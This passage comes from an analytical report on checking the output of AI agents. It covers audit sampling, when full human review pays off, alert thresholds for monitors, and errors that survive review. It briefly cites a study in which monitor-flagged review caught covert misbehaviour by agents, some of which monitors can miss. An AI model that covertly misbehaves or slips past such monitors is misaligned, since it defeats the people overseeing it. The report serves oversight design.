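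The target is the share of errors that escape review, not the share of accepted work that is wrong. If an agent is wrong on 20% of tasks and 10% of those errors escape review, 2% of all results are wrong and unreviewed. The guarantee is weak when errors are rare, because the method learns only from the errors it finds. Gibbs and colleagues offer a version for rare errors that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. Both versions assume that the human auditor is always right.

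Audits can replace full review when individual mistakes are tolerable and reversible, and the sample resembles the work the organisation will release next. The organisation needs a new sample whenever the agent, verifier or mix of tasks changes.

Sample audits cannot replace review of every result when a rare failure would be very costly. A 1% error limit on 9,000 results a week still allows 90 errors. Suppose one result in 10,000 causes $10 million of damage, an average of $1,000 per result. A sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including such a case, and it would take about 30,000 audits without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Reviewing every result at $100 each would be worthwhile if it prevented more than a tenth of these failures.

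### Sending the riskiest work to people

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for individual tasks. Human review pays when:

chance of an error × cost of the error × share of errors that reviewers catch > cost of the review

If 2% of accepted results are wrong and reviewers catch 65% of errors, a $100 review makes sense only when a mistake would cost more than about $7,700. The organisation can estimate the chance of an error from audits, but the cost of a mistake depends on where the result will be used.

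*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes a coarser version for research, in which automated checks cover routine properties, people inspect random samples and flagged items, and high-stakes claims get full review. Li and colleagues add that people or institutions should keep the authority to set goals and should sign off where rules require someone to be accountable. Neither paper tests whether its scheme reduces errors.

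Some evidence supports concentrating human attention on flagged cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a study by Kale and colleagues in which people reviewed only the cases a monitor flagged. This caught about 15% more covert misbehaviour than reviewing everything, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The study used staged misbehaviour, so the gain may not carry over to ordinary mistakes in software.

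Even a 1% false alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers. If agents completed 9,000 tasks a week, each involving 50 actions, a monitor that checked every action would raise about 4,500 false alarms. Jarmak therefore recommends calculating the expected number of alerts before choosing a threshold. She suggests fixed rules for exact violations, a model judge for questions of context, and an investigating agent only when the answer depends on a sequence of actions. She acknowledges that nobody has independently measured the benefit of that order.

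An alert also needs someone with the power to act on it. Jarmak recommends that each alert include the name of the person who decides, the evidence, and what stays paused until that person decides. Reviewers should sample work that the monitor did not flag, especially the kinds it is likely to miss.

Work that people review can still contain errors. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system for organising battery data, calculates its remaining errors by multiplying the automatically accepted share by its error rate, which assumes that reviewers are always right. But participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues missed small errors that mattered. Suppose automated checks accept 80% of the delivered work and 1% of that is wrong, while people review the other 20% and 13% of that is still wrong after review. Then 3.4% of all the work is wrong, and about three quarters of the errors are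 in the part that people reviewed.

### Which inputs have evidence

The model's inputs rest on very uneven evidence:

| Input | Evidence |
|---|---|
| H and its growth | METR's measurements, with wide intervals and mostly on work that a program can score |
| f and r | Measurements for particular verifiers, mostly on tasks much shorter than a week |
| Change in f with task length | A few comparisons on short computer tasks |
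| V and its growth | No published series, apparently |
| q | No direct measurement |
| Lengths of delegated tasks | Assumed here |
| Growth in the number of tasks | Figures from a few companies; ninefold growth is an assumption |

Coverage depends heavily on the assumed task lengths. When V equals H, coverage is 93% if the median task is an eighth of H, 84% if it is a quarter, and 69% if it is half. A company could replace this assumption with its own data by having experts estimate how long a sample of its delegated tasks would take a person.

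Task length is also an imperfect guide to how hard a result is to check. The Bun port was about a year of work for a small team, yet existing tests could check most of it. A one-page legal opinion might take an hour to write and have no outcome to check until a court rules. A verifier can therefore handle one task but not another of equal length, and a single V doesn't distinguish between them.

An organisation could get a more useful estimate if it grouped its work by the evidence available, such as a full test suite, source documents or only an expert's opinion. It could then measure f and r at several task lengths within each group. To calculate coverage, it would multiply each group's share of the work by the fraction of that group that stays within tolerance, then add the results.
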